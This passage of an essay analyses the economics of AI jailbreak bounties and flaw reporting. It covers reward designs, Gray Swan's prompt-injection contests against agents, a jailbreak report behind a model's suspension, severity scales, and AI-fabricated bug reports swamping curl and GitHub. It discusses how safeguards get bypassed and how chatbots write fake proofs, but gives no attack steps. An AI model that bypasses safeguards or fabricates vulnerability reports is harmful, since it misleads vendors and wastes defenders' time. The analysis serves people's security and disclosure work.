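| Anthropic, later in 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | First to get ten answers with one prompt | $25,000 |
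| OpenAI, GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | First to get five answers with one prompt, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing | Each new universal jailbreak, graded on the answers | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, ongoing | Universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

The top rewards have risen at both companies, perhaps because jailbreaks have become harder to find or because the companies now consider them more dangerous. A finder who thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $50,000 has an expected reward of $2,500, enough to pay for 50 hours of work at $50 an hour.

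### One prize or a reward for each finding

A contest that gives its only prize to the first jailbreak takes the duplicate rule much further, because a later finder gets nothing even if her jailbreak works in a completely different way.

Suppose 50 equally skilled people compete for one $25,000 prize. If someone is certain to win, each has a 2% chance, worth $500 on average. At $50 an hour, that justifies ten hours of work. But nobody may succeed, so the contest is worth less than $500 to each entrant.

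If 50 entrants compete for a single $25,000 prize and each independently has a chance f of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − f)^50. The company's expected cost is $25,000 times that chance, and each entrant's expected winnings are one-fiftieth of that cost. If the company instead paid $25,000 for every distinct jailbreak, each entrant could expect f × $25,000, however well the others did.

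| Each entrant's chance of success | Value to each: one prize | Value to each: every finding paid | Company's cost: one prize | Company's cost: every finding paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $198 | $250 | $9,900 | $12,500 |
| 2% | $318 | $500 | $15,900 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $497 | $2,500 | $24,900 | $125,000 |

The two designs differ little when jailbreaks are rare, because there will seldom be a second winner. When jailbreaks are common, the contest costs the company far less, but it gives finders little reason to join and doesn't reward those who come second for explaining what they found. A company that wants to know how many different weaknesses its safeguard has would do better to pay for each finding, as Anthropic's ongoing program does. It could cap the total payout, as long as it tells finders when the money is running out.

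Inviting fewer people improves each entrant's odds of winning. If each has a 2% chance of finding a jailbreak, cutting the field from fifty to ten raises the expected value of the single prize from $318 to $457 per entrant. But it also lowers the chance that anyone finds a jailbreak from 64% to 18%, so a company that vets applicants strictly may learn less. The loss is smaller if the applicants it rejects had little chance of succeeding.

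Entrants differ in skill, and a beginner competing against experts may have almost no chance of winning. Partial awards, such as those OpenAI can give at its discretion, make entry more attractive to people who doubt they will come first. They also bring the company reports of attacks that nearly worked, which its engineers may find almost as useful as the winning attack.

### Public contests for attacks on agents

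Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, runs public contests on a platform called the Arena. Its contest in October and November 2026 offered $300,000 for prompt injections against AI agents and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The sponsors split the cost of running the contest, and a finder can test several companies' models without applying to each company.

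The agents under attack work in simulated environments, so a successful attack doesn't expose a real person's email. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week, which gave people who joined late or started badly another chance to win. A person has to direct any AI agent used to compete, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore an agent that misbehaves. The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards in place. Models without safeguards appear only in private arenas, where Gray Swan vets participants and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

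When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical work, partly because contestants have to set up the material the agent will read. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thought it would have shrunk if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them engaged.

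Gray Swan tries to attract newcomers with beginner exercises, training certificates and the prospect of paid testing work. These benefits may matter more than the prize money to someone with little chance of winning it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak contributed to the withdrawal of a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

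On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company thought officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

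By the end of the month, Anthropic was more definite. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

News outlets gave a similar account and added details. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, Politico reported that Amazon had raised the matter with senior officials the day before the order, and that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having used the same method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned this to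 the company. The jailbreak report was very probably the immediate cause of the suspension, though fears about foreign access may have made the government more willing to act.

It is less clear that the finding was serious. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But according to Techzine's *Fix this code*, Katie Moussouris, who said she was the only outside expert to have read the report, denied that any jailbreak had occurred. She considered the work an ordinary part of defending software. More than a hundred security leaders, including Moussouris, asked the government to reverse the restrictions.

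The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Even a minor jailbreak can therefore harm a company if it has to respond by blocking legitimate work.

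### Whether a vendor still wants to know

The episode gives companies a reason not to ask for jailbreak reports. Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks, so a report it pays for could lead to another suspension. A company in this position might be tempted to set a narrow scope, or to rate a finding as minor when the evidence is ambiguous.

However, refusing reports wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because the finding reached the government through another company. If outsiders will find a jailbreak anyway, the developer benefits from hearing about it early enough to fix it or gather evidence that it is harmless. Asking for reports makes sense if the early warning lowers the chance of a suspension by more than the duty to notify raises it. That depends largely on whether officials treat a prompt report as a sign of good security or as proof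 that the model is unsafe.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it invited more reports by opening a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks (those that unlock help with hacking). It also began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its later account of the safeguards named a reward. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, described the program as a bounty and contrasted it with ChatGPT's, which still excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic was trying to satisfy the government at the time, so its response is weak evidence of what a company would do without that pressure.

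### Rating a cyber jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four factors:

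- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. But if the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is that weaker models could do the same work. If that is right, the finding would probably have received the lowest level or close to it. An independent assessor would need to repeat the comparison with other models,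 because the rating depends so heavily on it.

The same jailbreak can also become less serious over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero. If a company based rewards on this scale, a finder who waited could earn less only because other companies had released better models.

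Discoverability would be a poor basis for a reward, because a public technique gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This scoring makes sense for judging urgency, but if it also set the reward, a finder would earn less for keeping a technique secret than if it had leaked. A company could avoid this by using all four factors to decide how fast to respond and leaving out discoverability when it sets the payment.

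### The price of confidentiality

The non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's ongoing program covers jailbreaks, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models and the names of other participants. Without permission, participants may reveal only that the program exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic may use, share or publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything more.

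Some of this secrecy is justified. Unlike an ordinary bug report, a list of questions about biological weapons and a method for getting them answered remains dangerous after the flaw is fixed, because the answers are still harmful and the method may still work on another company's model. A detailed account of a classifier could also show attackers which requests it tends to miss.

But these terms cover far more than the dangerous material. They prevent finders from publishing their work or having a public record of it, and can leave customers unaware that someone defeated the model's protections. Other developers may not hear of a weakness their own models share unless Anthropic tells them.

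The agreement also binds only the people who sign it, so someone outside the program who finds the same jailbreak can post it online. Anthropic says one aim of the program is to provide a central channel for reporting publicly available jailbreaks, so it evidently expects some to appear elsewhere first. If the terms drive away people who want to publish, more of them may work outside the program, where Anthropic can't control what they release.

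A developer could keep the questions, answers and working prompts secret but still let finders describe the general weakness once it is fixed. It could also publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successful attacks, much as HackerOne did for the eight-level challenge. Those figures would help outsiders judge a safeguard without revealing how to defeat it. Some methods may be so simple that even a general description would let others repeat them, and for those the developer could publish only the severity level.

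### What an unclaimed prize shows

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. This is some evidence that such jailbreaks were hard to find, but it would be stronger if Anthropic also published how many people took part, how skilled they were and how much they could have won.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. If a jailbreak of this kind takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and each hour has the same small chance of success, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 hours of testing will find nothing. A criminal group with 25 people working full time could put in the same effort in a week. Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours when it also counted testing by its own staff, government testers and private firms,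 which makes the failure to find a universal jailbreak more reassuring. The company still thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

A prize can also go unclaimed because the reward is too small or the terms put people off. Someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to keep using it or sell it, and a company that counts only claimed prizes will wrongly take the lack of a claim as evidence of safety. The bounty may also test for too narrow a kind of flaw. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the government acted on a finding that Anthropic considered far short of a universal jailbreak, so even an accurate bounty result could be of little use in judging the risk of a suspension.

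The developer also decides whether a jailbreak counts. After a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim, according to Kovacs of SecurityWeek. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but an independent judge with access to the questions and answers would give outsiders more reason to trust such decisions and the unclaimed prizes that result from them.

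## The time a report costs: finding the channel, writing it up and waiting

People in an invited campaign know where to send a jailbreak and which questions it has to get the model to answer. Someone who finds a flaw outside a campaign has to find out who will accept it, read that company's rules, show that the flaw is real and fill in a form. They may then have to answer questions, argue about severity and wait for a fix, payment or permission to publish.

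In the earlier example, writing up a single report to one company took four of the project's 20 hours, time worth $200 to the finder. The hours increase quickly when a flaw appears only some of the time or affects several companies' models.

### Twelve ways to report an AI flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, using information they looked up between July 2025 and January 2026. AI developers run four of the systems and accept reports only about their own products, while the other eight accept reports about anyone's products. In the table, "kinds of information" means categories that a form explicitly requests, such as severity or steps to reproduce the flaw.

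| System | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No | No |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI rewards | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN (Mozilla's AI bounty) | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes |
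| AIAAIC (incident database) | 9 | 10 | 9 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No | No |
| OECD (framework, not yet a public form) | 7 | 29 | 21 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA (US cybersecurity agency) | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | 15 | 53 | 19 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI (the proposed common form) | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes | Yes |

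Of the 12 existing systems, three allow anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations, and nine can make a reported problem public. AI developers seldom pass reports on to one another, so rival companies may not hear about a flaw even when a sharing process exists.

Reporting anonymously may also have become harder since the survey. Anthropic's entry describes a disclosure program that the company closed in May 2026. HackerOne, which hosted that program, began requiring finders to verify their identities in the third quarter of the year, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). Verification takes some protection away from finders who worry about legal threats, although it is also hard to pay an anonymous finder or ask them questions.

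Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, 14 were academics and three came from bug bounty platforms. From the comparison and these conversations, the researchers identified five problems:

- Finders have trouble locating the right channel and learning what will happen to a report. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, and few AI researchers know about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
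- Scope is ambiguous, and each system sorts flaws and harms into its own categories. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward program.
- Forms collect different information and often omit what engineers need. Most record the model's name but have no separate field for its version, or for whether the finder used it through a website or another company's product.
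- Even the recipients that share reports have no common format for them.
- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

### Proving that the flaw is real

A finder can confirm some website flaws in minutes, such as when changing a digit in a web address opens a stranger's page. But an AI model may behave differently each time it gets the same input. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that a problem with a machine-learning model therefore has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, unlike most software bugs.

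The email theft in the earlier sample report shows how this adds time. The attack worked in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%, and OpenAI's safety program requires a success rate of at least 50%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes rates below the threshold. If the finder ran 40 attempts and 28 succeeded, the interval would be about 54% to 83%, entirely above 50%. At three minutes per attempt, the extra 20 take an hour. A reviewer might accept the first 20, but the finder can't be sure of that when deciding how long to test.

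The model may also change while the finder is working. Users of an online service often can't see which version they have, and an attack that worked on Monday may fail on Friday because the developer has updated the service. Without the version number, the developer's staff may test a newer model and conclude that the flaw never existed. Finders can reduce this risk by recording the time and settings of each test, which takes a little longer but may prevent a dispute.

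### Waiting for answers, money and permission

Slow or missing replies were the top challenge for the hunters that Akgul and colleagues surveyed, but hunters meant different delays. Five interviewees cared about the time to payment, while one each mentioned the first reply, the severity decision and the patch. A company that acknowledges every report within a day can therefore still frustrate hunters by paying them months later. Four interviewees found late payment more tolerable if the program kept them informed. The study measured how much delays bother hunters rather than how many days they last, so finders can't use it to estimate their wait.

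A late payment costs the finder money even if she does no further work. Suppose a $5,000 reward arrives six months late, and she would have used it to pay off a debt at 10% annual interest. The delay costs her about $250 in interest, which is more than the value of the four hours she spent on the write-up if her time is worth less than $62.50 an hour.

Delays may get worse as companies receive more reports: HackerOne's volume rose by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, as Ng reported.

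Disputes take more time. Sixteen of Akgul's 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's assessment, usually over whether a flaw was valid, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. They could ask the platform to mediate, but platforms generally can't overrule the company. One hunter could ask about progress only every two weeks and saw no sign that anything was happening. Others had better experiences, particularly when a mediator explained a technical point to the company's staff.

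An independent panel is another way to settle disputes. At DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, organizers gave people testing an AI model a written description of what it was meant to do. Participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and an outside panel ruled on disagreements. This worked at a single event, but a company would have to give up some control over its rewards to offer it all year.

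Finders who want to publish can set their own terms if they haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws in the AI systems it evaluates. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful use by an attacker, and fixable in a specific, feasible way. Transluce tells developers about these vulnerabilities before it publishes, but the policy is also meant to preserve its freedom to publish research on flaws. Requiring a feasible fix is sensible because a finder who promised to wait for a fix to a vague behavioral problem might never get to publish.

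### One form for several companies

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI and the paper that followed, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre. Participants called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI companies and better ways to share finders' reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. HackerOne, which would probably gain business from these proposals, backed them and added that finders need a safe harbor and clear rules for testing.

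The FLARE-AI form puts part of that proposal into practice. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the software stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

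The finder then sees only the questions that fit her type of report. She names the affected systems, describes the flaw and its effects, and can attach evidence. The software produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on her answers. If she names three companies' models, for example, it selects those companies, along with any suitable coordinators and databases. She can remove recipients or download the file and send it herself.

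A report can go to CERT/CC. If its staff think the report warrants it, they contact the affected companies and can give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability.

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI saves time. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the problems they pointed out, such as questions with no "unknown" option and a field labeled "policy violations" that seemed to make finders admit to wrongdoing. These sessions suggest the final form is easier to use than the first draft, but they didn't test whether it is faster than the forms it would replace. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and triage to future research.

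The system was also still a demonstration when its designers released it on July 1, 2026. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. The designers invited readers to submit a first test report.

### One flaw, five developers

Suppose the hidden instruction on the garden furniture page works on assistants from five developers. Zhu and colleagues estimate, without having measured it, that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. For an eight-hour day, that is 40 minutes per form, which seems a reasonable starting point.

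The rest of the example uses assumed times. For each developer, the finder needs 30 minutes to find the channel and read the rules, an hour to reproduce the attack and 30 minutes to answer questions. The shared form takes her 30 minutes to learn and an hour to fill in, because she has to describe five systems. In the last column, a coordinator tests the other four assistants and deals with their developers.

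| Task | Five separate forms | One shared form | Shared form and coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the channel and reading the rules | 2 h 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Reproducing the flaw | 5 h | 5 h | 1 h |
| Filling in forms | 3 h 20 min | 1 h | 1 h |
| Answering questions | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 13 h 20 min | 9 h | 3 h |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $667 | $450 | $150 |

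The shared form cuts the finder's time by about a third. A coordinator saves her much more time by taking on testing and correspondence, which make up most of the work. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, who advised the FLARE-AI team, expects CERT/CC to check whether flaws affect other companies' products, but its staff will have to choose which reports are worth the effort.

These savings depend on developers accepting the form. If only two of the five do, the finder also has to file three separate reports, and her total falls by just 50 minutes, to 12 hours and 30 minutes.

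A finder may not consider spending 13 hours. She may tell only one developer, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes under the same assumptions. With the shared form and a coordinator, she could alert all five in 20 minutes more. The main benefit might then be that more companies learn of the flaw, even though the finder saves no time.

If all five developers pay for this kind of flaw, a finder with a 42% chance of earning $5,000 from each has good reason to fill in five forms. She would probably have to report to each company separately anyway, because each bounty has its own rules. A shared form would probably help most with flaws that earn nothing, such as the biased loan advice, because even an hour of paperwork may put someone off reporting them.

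### How long should the form be?

Finders told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage reports. But recipients wanted more detail, so they could reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team without writing back to the finder.

Suppose 100 people would complete a short form, but staff need an hour to sort out each report because details are missing. A longer form halves the staff time per report, but 40 people give up before the end. The company now spends 30 hours on 60 reports instead of 100 hours on 100. Whether this is better depends on what the 40 people had found. Professionals are used to forms and hope for a reward, so those who give up are more likely to be ordinary users, such as someone who opened a chatbot to plan a party and saw another person's conversation.

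A company can ask for many details while requiring only a few. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, said it had limited the required fields in its AI incident form to make sharing easier, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). Longpre and colleagues later counted 53 fields in that form, the most of any system they compared, and 15 of them were required. People who see 53 fields may leave before noticing that most are optional.

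The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and hides questions that don't apply. Its roughly 30 fields cover 22 kinds of information, while MITRE's form covers 19 with 53 fields, so a form can be shorter without collecting less. OpenAI's security form covers 11 kinds with seven fields, and Anthropic's form covers 10 with up to 20. FLARE-AI's designers chose the categories for this comparison, which may favor their own form.

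Some questions on a report form waste time because finders can't answer them. Academics have pointed out that an outsider usually can't tell whether a flaw came from a model's training data or its hidden instructions. The company's staff can look that up, but they can't recover the exact prompt or the time of the test unless the finder recorded them.

### Leaks, rivals and responsibility

A shared channel could help attackers if it exposed a collection of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which removes the most obvious target, but every recipient still holds a copy. If each has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 11% with 12. The designers plan to send full technical details only to developers and public information to incident databases. A finder can also leave out recipients who have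 no part in fixing the flaw.

Companies with similar models can gain from sharing reports of flaws, because each can also receive reports from the others. They may still not want rivals to learn about their weaknesses, and a few may hope that a competitor stays vulnerable. More than 120 technology organizations proposed an exchange in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Their draft provides for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organizations, and independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. The exchange wouldn't by itself give outside finders a place to report.

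When a report reaches several companies, it can also be unclear which of them should act. If the flaw is in a model that one company makes and four others build into their products, each may wait for another to fix it. The finder also has to decide whose schedule to follow before publishing. If each of the five companies has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish in time is only 33%. If any of them is late, the finder must either wait for the slowest or publish while some users are still exposed. A coordinator can set one deadline for everyone, but has limited power to make a company meet it.

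Experts cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* thought FLARE-AI could improve safety but would need the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate reports. A US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. That would put an official body in charge of the channel, but a government database of unfixed flaws would raise the worry about leaks again.

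The same experts warned that FLARE-AI would have to filter out irrelevant reports. Security researchers told its designers that people could also flood the system with reports that differ only slightly in their prompts or outputs. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact copies. Without a filter, a shared channel makes bad reports as easy to distribute as good ones. If someone spends three minutes on a worthless report and sends it to 12 organizations, and each spends ten minutes reading it, the recipients spend two hours on it in total.

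## Machine-written reports and the cost of triage

Language models have made worthless reports much easier to produce. Someone who once needed an afternoon to invent a convincing flaw can now have a chatbot write the report, with technical terms, a severity rating and a made-up demonstration. Vendor staff who know the software still have to spend time checking whether any of it is true.

If checking a report costs t and a share v of reports is valid, the vendor spends t/v on checking for each valid report, in addition to any reward. At $100 per check, the checking cost per valid report is about $667 when 15% of reports are valid, and it rises to $2,000 if that share falls to 5%.

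Suppose someone has a machine write 1,000 reports at almost no cost, and each has a 2% chance of earning $500. He can expect to earn $10,000. The vendor pays him that and spends another $100,000 checking the reports. He has little reason to test the claims before sending them, because testing takes time and false claims carry no penalty. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags described this mismatch in incentives in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), well before chatbots could write reports, and modeled ways for platforms to get finders to do more of the checking themselves.

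### What happened at curl

The best-documented case is curl, Stenberg's open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. The project paid for vulnerability reports from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. In that time, finders earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). More than 15% of reports used to be valid, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% were.

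Three or four people looked at each report for between 30 minutes and three hours, according to the website CoClaw. If each of them spent that long, a report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. At a validity rate of 5%, curl's team would have spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 hours at 15%. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, but curl's own team had to put in the tripled time.

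Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of January 16, 2026 that seven reports had arrived within 16 hours that week. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. He hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to make things up.

Rewards alone can't explain curl's problem. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that rewards were a large part of the problem but did not know why curl was affected more than the others. One possible reason is that curl is better known.

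Far fewer reports arrived in February, after the bounty ended, but curl had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may just not have found the new address. GitHub's system didn't suit the team, partly because they could not publish invalid reports there, and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Reports then came in faster than ever and were much better. The table combines figures from several of Stenberg's posts, including *curl bug-bounty stats*, *High-Quality Chaos* and *The pressure*. I worked out the rate for 2025 from his comparison with 2026.

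| Period | Rewards | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | About six a month | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About one every two days | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | More than one a day | 15–16% |

When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Almost every report now showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the rewards may also have driven away people who reported made-up flaws, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. Curl received twice as many reports without rewards as it had when it paid.

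They also show that the t/v formula leaves out the work that follows once a report is confirmed. At $100 per check, the cost of finding each valid report fell back from $2,000 to about $667, yet the team had far more to do. Suppose each confirmed vulnerability takes another $1,000 of work for the patch and the public advisory. In 2025, curl would have spent about $1,500 a month checking 15 reports and $750 handling the valid ones. With 30 reports a month, 15% of them valid, it would spend $3,000 on checking and $4,500 on handling the valid ones, more than three times as much in total.

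By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports and thought he might soon have to cut his hours. The team had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg reported 18 in his *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026.

Since October 26, curl has required finders to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, and only high and critical flaws stay confidential. Over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The change lets volunteers outside the security team share the work, though each report takes as much work as before. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before a fix ships. Stenberg accepted this for flaws that do limited damage, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would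 post a serious one publicly by mistake, because finders almost never understate the severity of what they find.

### GitHub's two tiers and Google's pause

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, kept its bounty but divided it. It had already started to require a working proof of concept and to send merchandise instead of money for low-risk findings, according to a summary of GitHub's *Raising the bar*. On July 27, 2026, it cut the rewards in its public program and opened a permanent invite-only program with faster responses and much higher pay. GitHub (2026) published both tables and the number of findings that earns an invitation:

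| Severity | Public reward | Invite-only reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's public program previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

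Finders in effect pay for membership by accepting lower rewards until they qualify. Someone who qualifies with two high-severity findings earns $10,000, when a member would have earned $40,000. Qualifying with seven low-severity findings costs only $5,250 in lost rewards, but they may take much longer to find. This could suit a professional who expects to find many more flaws in GitHub, but it is a bad deal for someone who will only ever find one, even a critical one.

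GitHub also set a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a finder's track record. Finders below it get up to four submissions to prove themselves. A newcomer whose reports are valid 80% of the time is almost certain to submit at least one valid report in four. The chance falls to about 48% if 15% of her reports are valid, and to about 8% if 2% are. The limit separates careful finders from careless ones fairly well, as long as a careless one can't open another account. GitHub has not published its report volumes or validity rates, so outsiders can't tell how bad the problem was or whether the changes have helped.

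Google went further with its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google has refused new reports of product vulnerabilities there since October 1, 2026, because automated submissions rose and the "vast majority" of them were invalid. Google gave no figures for this either.

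The pause is partial. Google still accepts reports about supply-chain problems and handles anything submitted earlier, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Its other bounties remain open, including the one for AI products. But the open-source program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per report, and someone who finds a flaw in Go may have nowhere to earn a reward for it until Google revises the rules. Google plans an update in early 2027.

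In the meantime, Google suggests that finders try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to the code. This could save its engineers a lot of time, because software can do much of the checking. Stenberg made the same point about curl, where some 200 automated jobs test a proposed code change before a person needs to look at it. Nothing comparable exists for a written claim that the code is unsafe. However, a patch takes more skill than a report, and an outsider can't write one for a closed product like ChatGPT.

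Intel's suspension of its bounty may not belong with these cases, because its cause is unconfirmed.

### Gates, proof and automatic checks

Each remedy for bad reports also keeps out some people with good ones:

| Remedy | How it saves time | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gate | Limits reports from people without a record | Newcomers, and customers who find a single flaw |
| Invitation tier | Gives staff time and money to finders with a record | People outside the established programs |
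| Required proof of concept | Rejects claims that nobody has tested | People who notice a problem but can't exploit it |
| Automated replay | Tests the proof before a person reads it | People with flaws that are hard to recreate |
| Refundable deposit | Makes false reports cost money | People who are poor, have no suitable means of payment or expect no reward |

A reputation gate relies on a reporter's past reports, so it is a poor guide to someone who has never filed one. A user who sees a stranger's conversation while planning a birthday party with a chatbot has no record and probably won't build one. Wang and colleagues thought most participants in Google's program were incidental finders like this. A vendor that uses a gate should therefore give them another way to report, such as a form in the product that automatically attaches the conversation and the time.

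Many programs now require a working proof of concept. Anthropic does, and it may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". This requirement makes the finder run tests that the vendor would otherwise have to run. It is less effective than it used to be, because a model can fabricate the proof too. Sophos received a report so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce it before they realized it was entirely fabricated.

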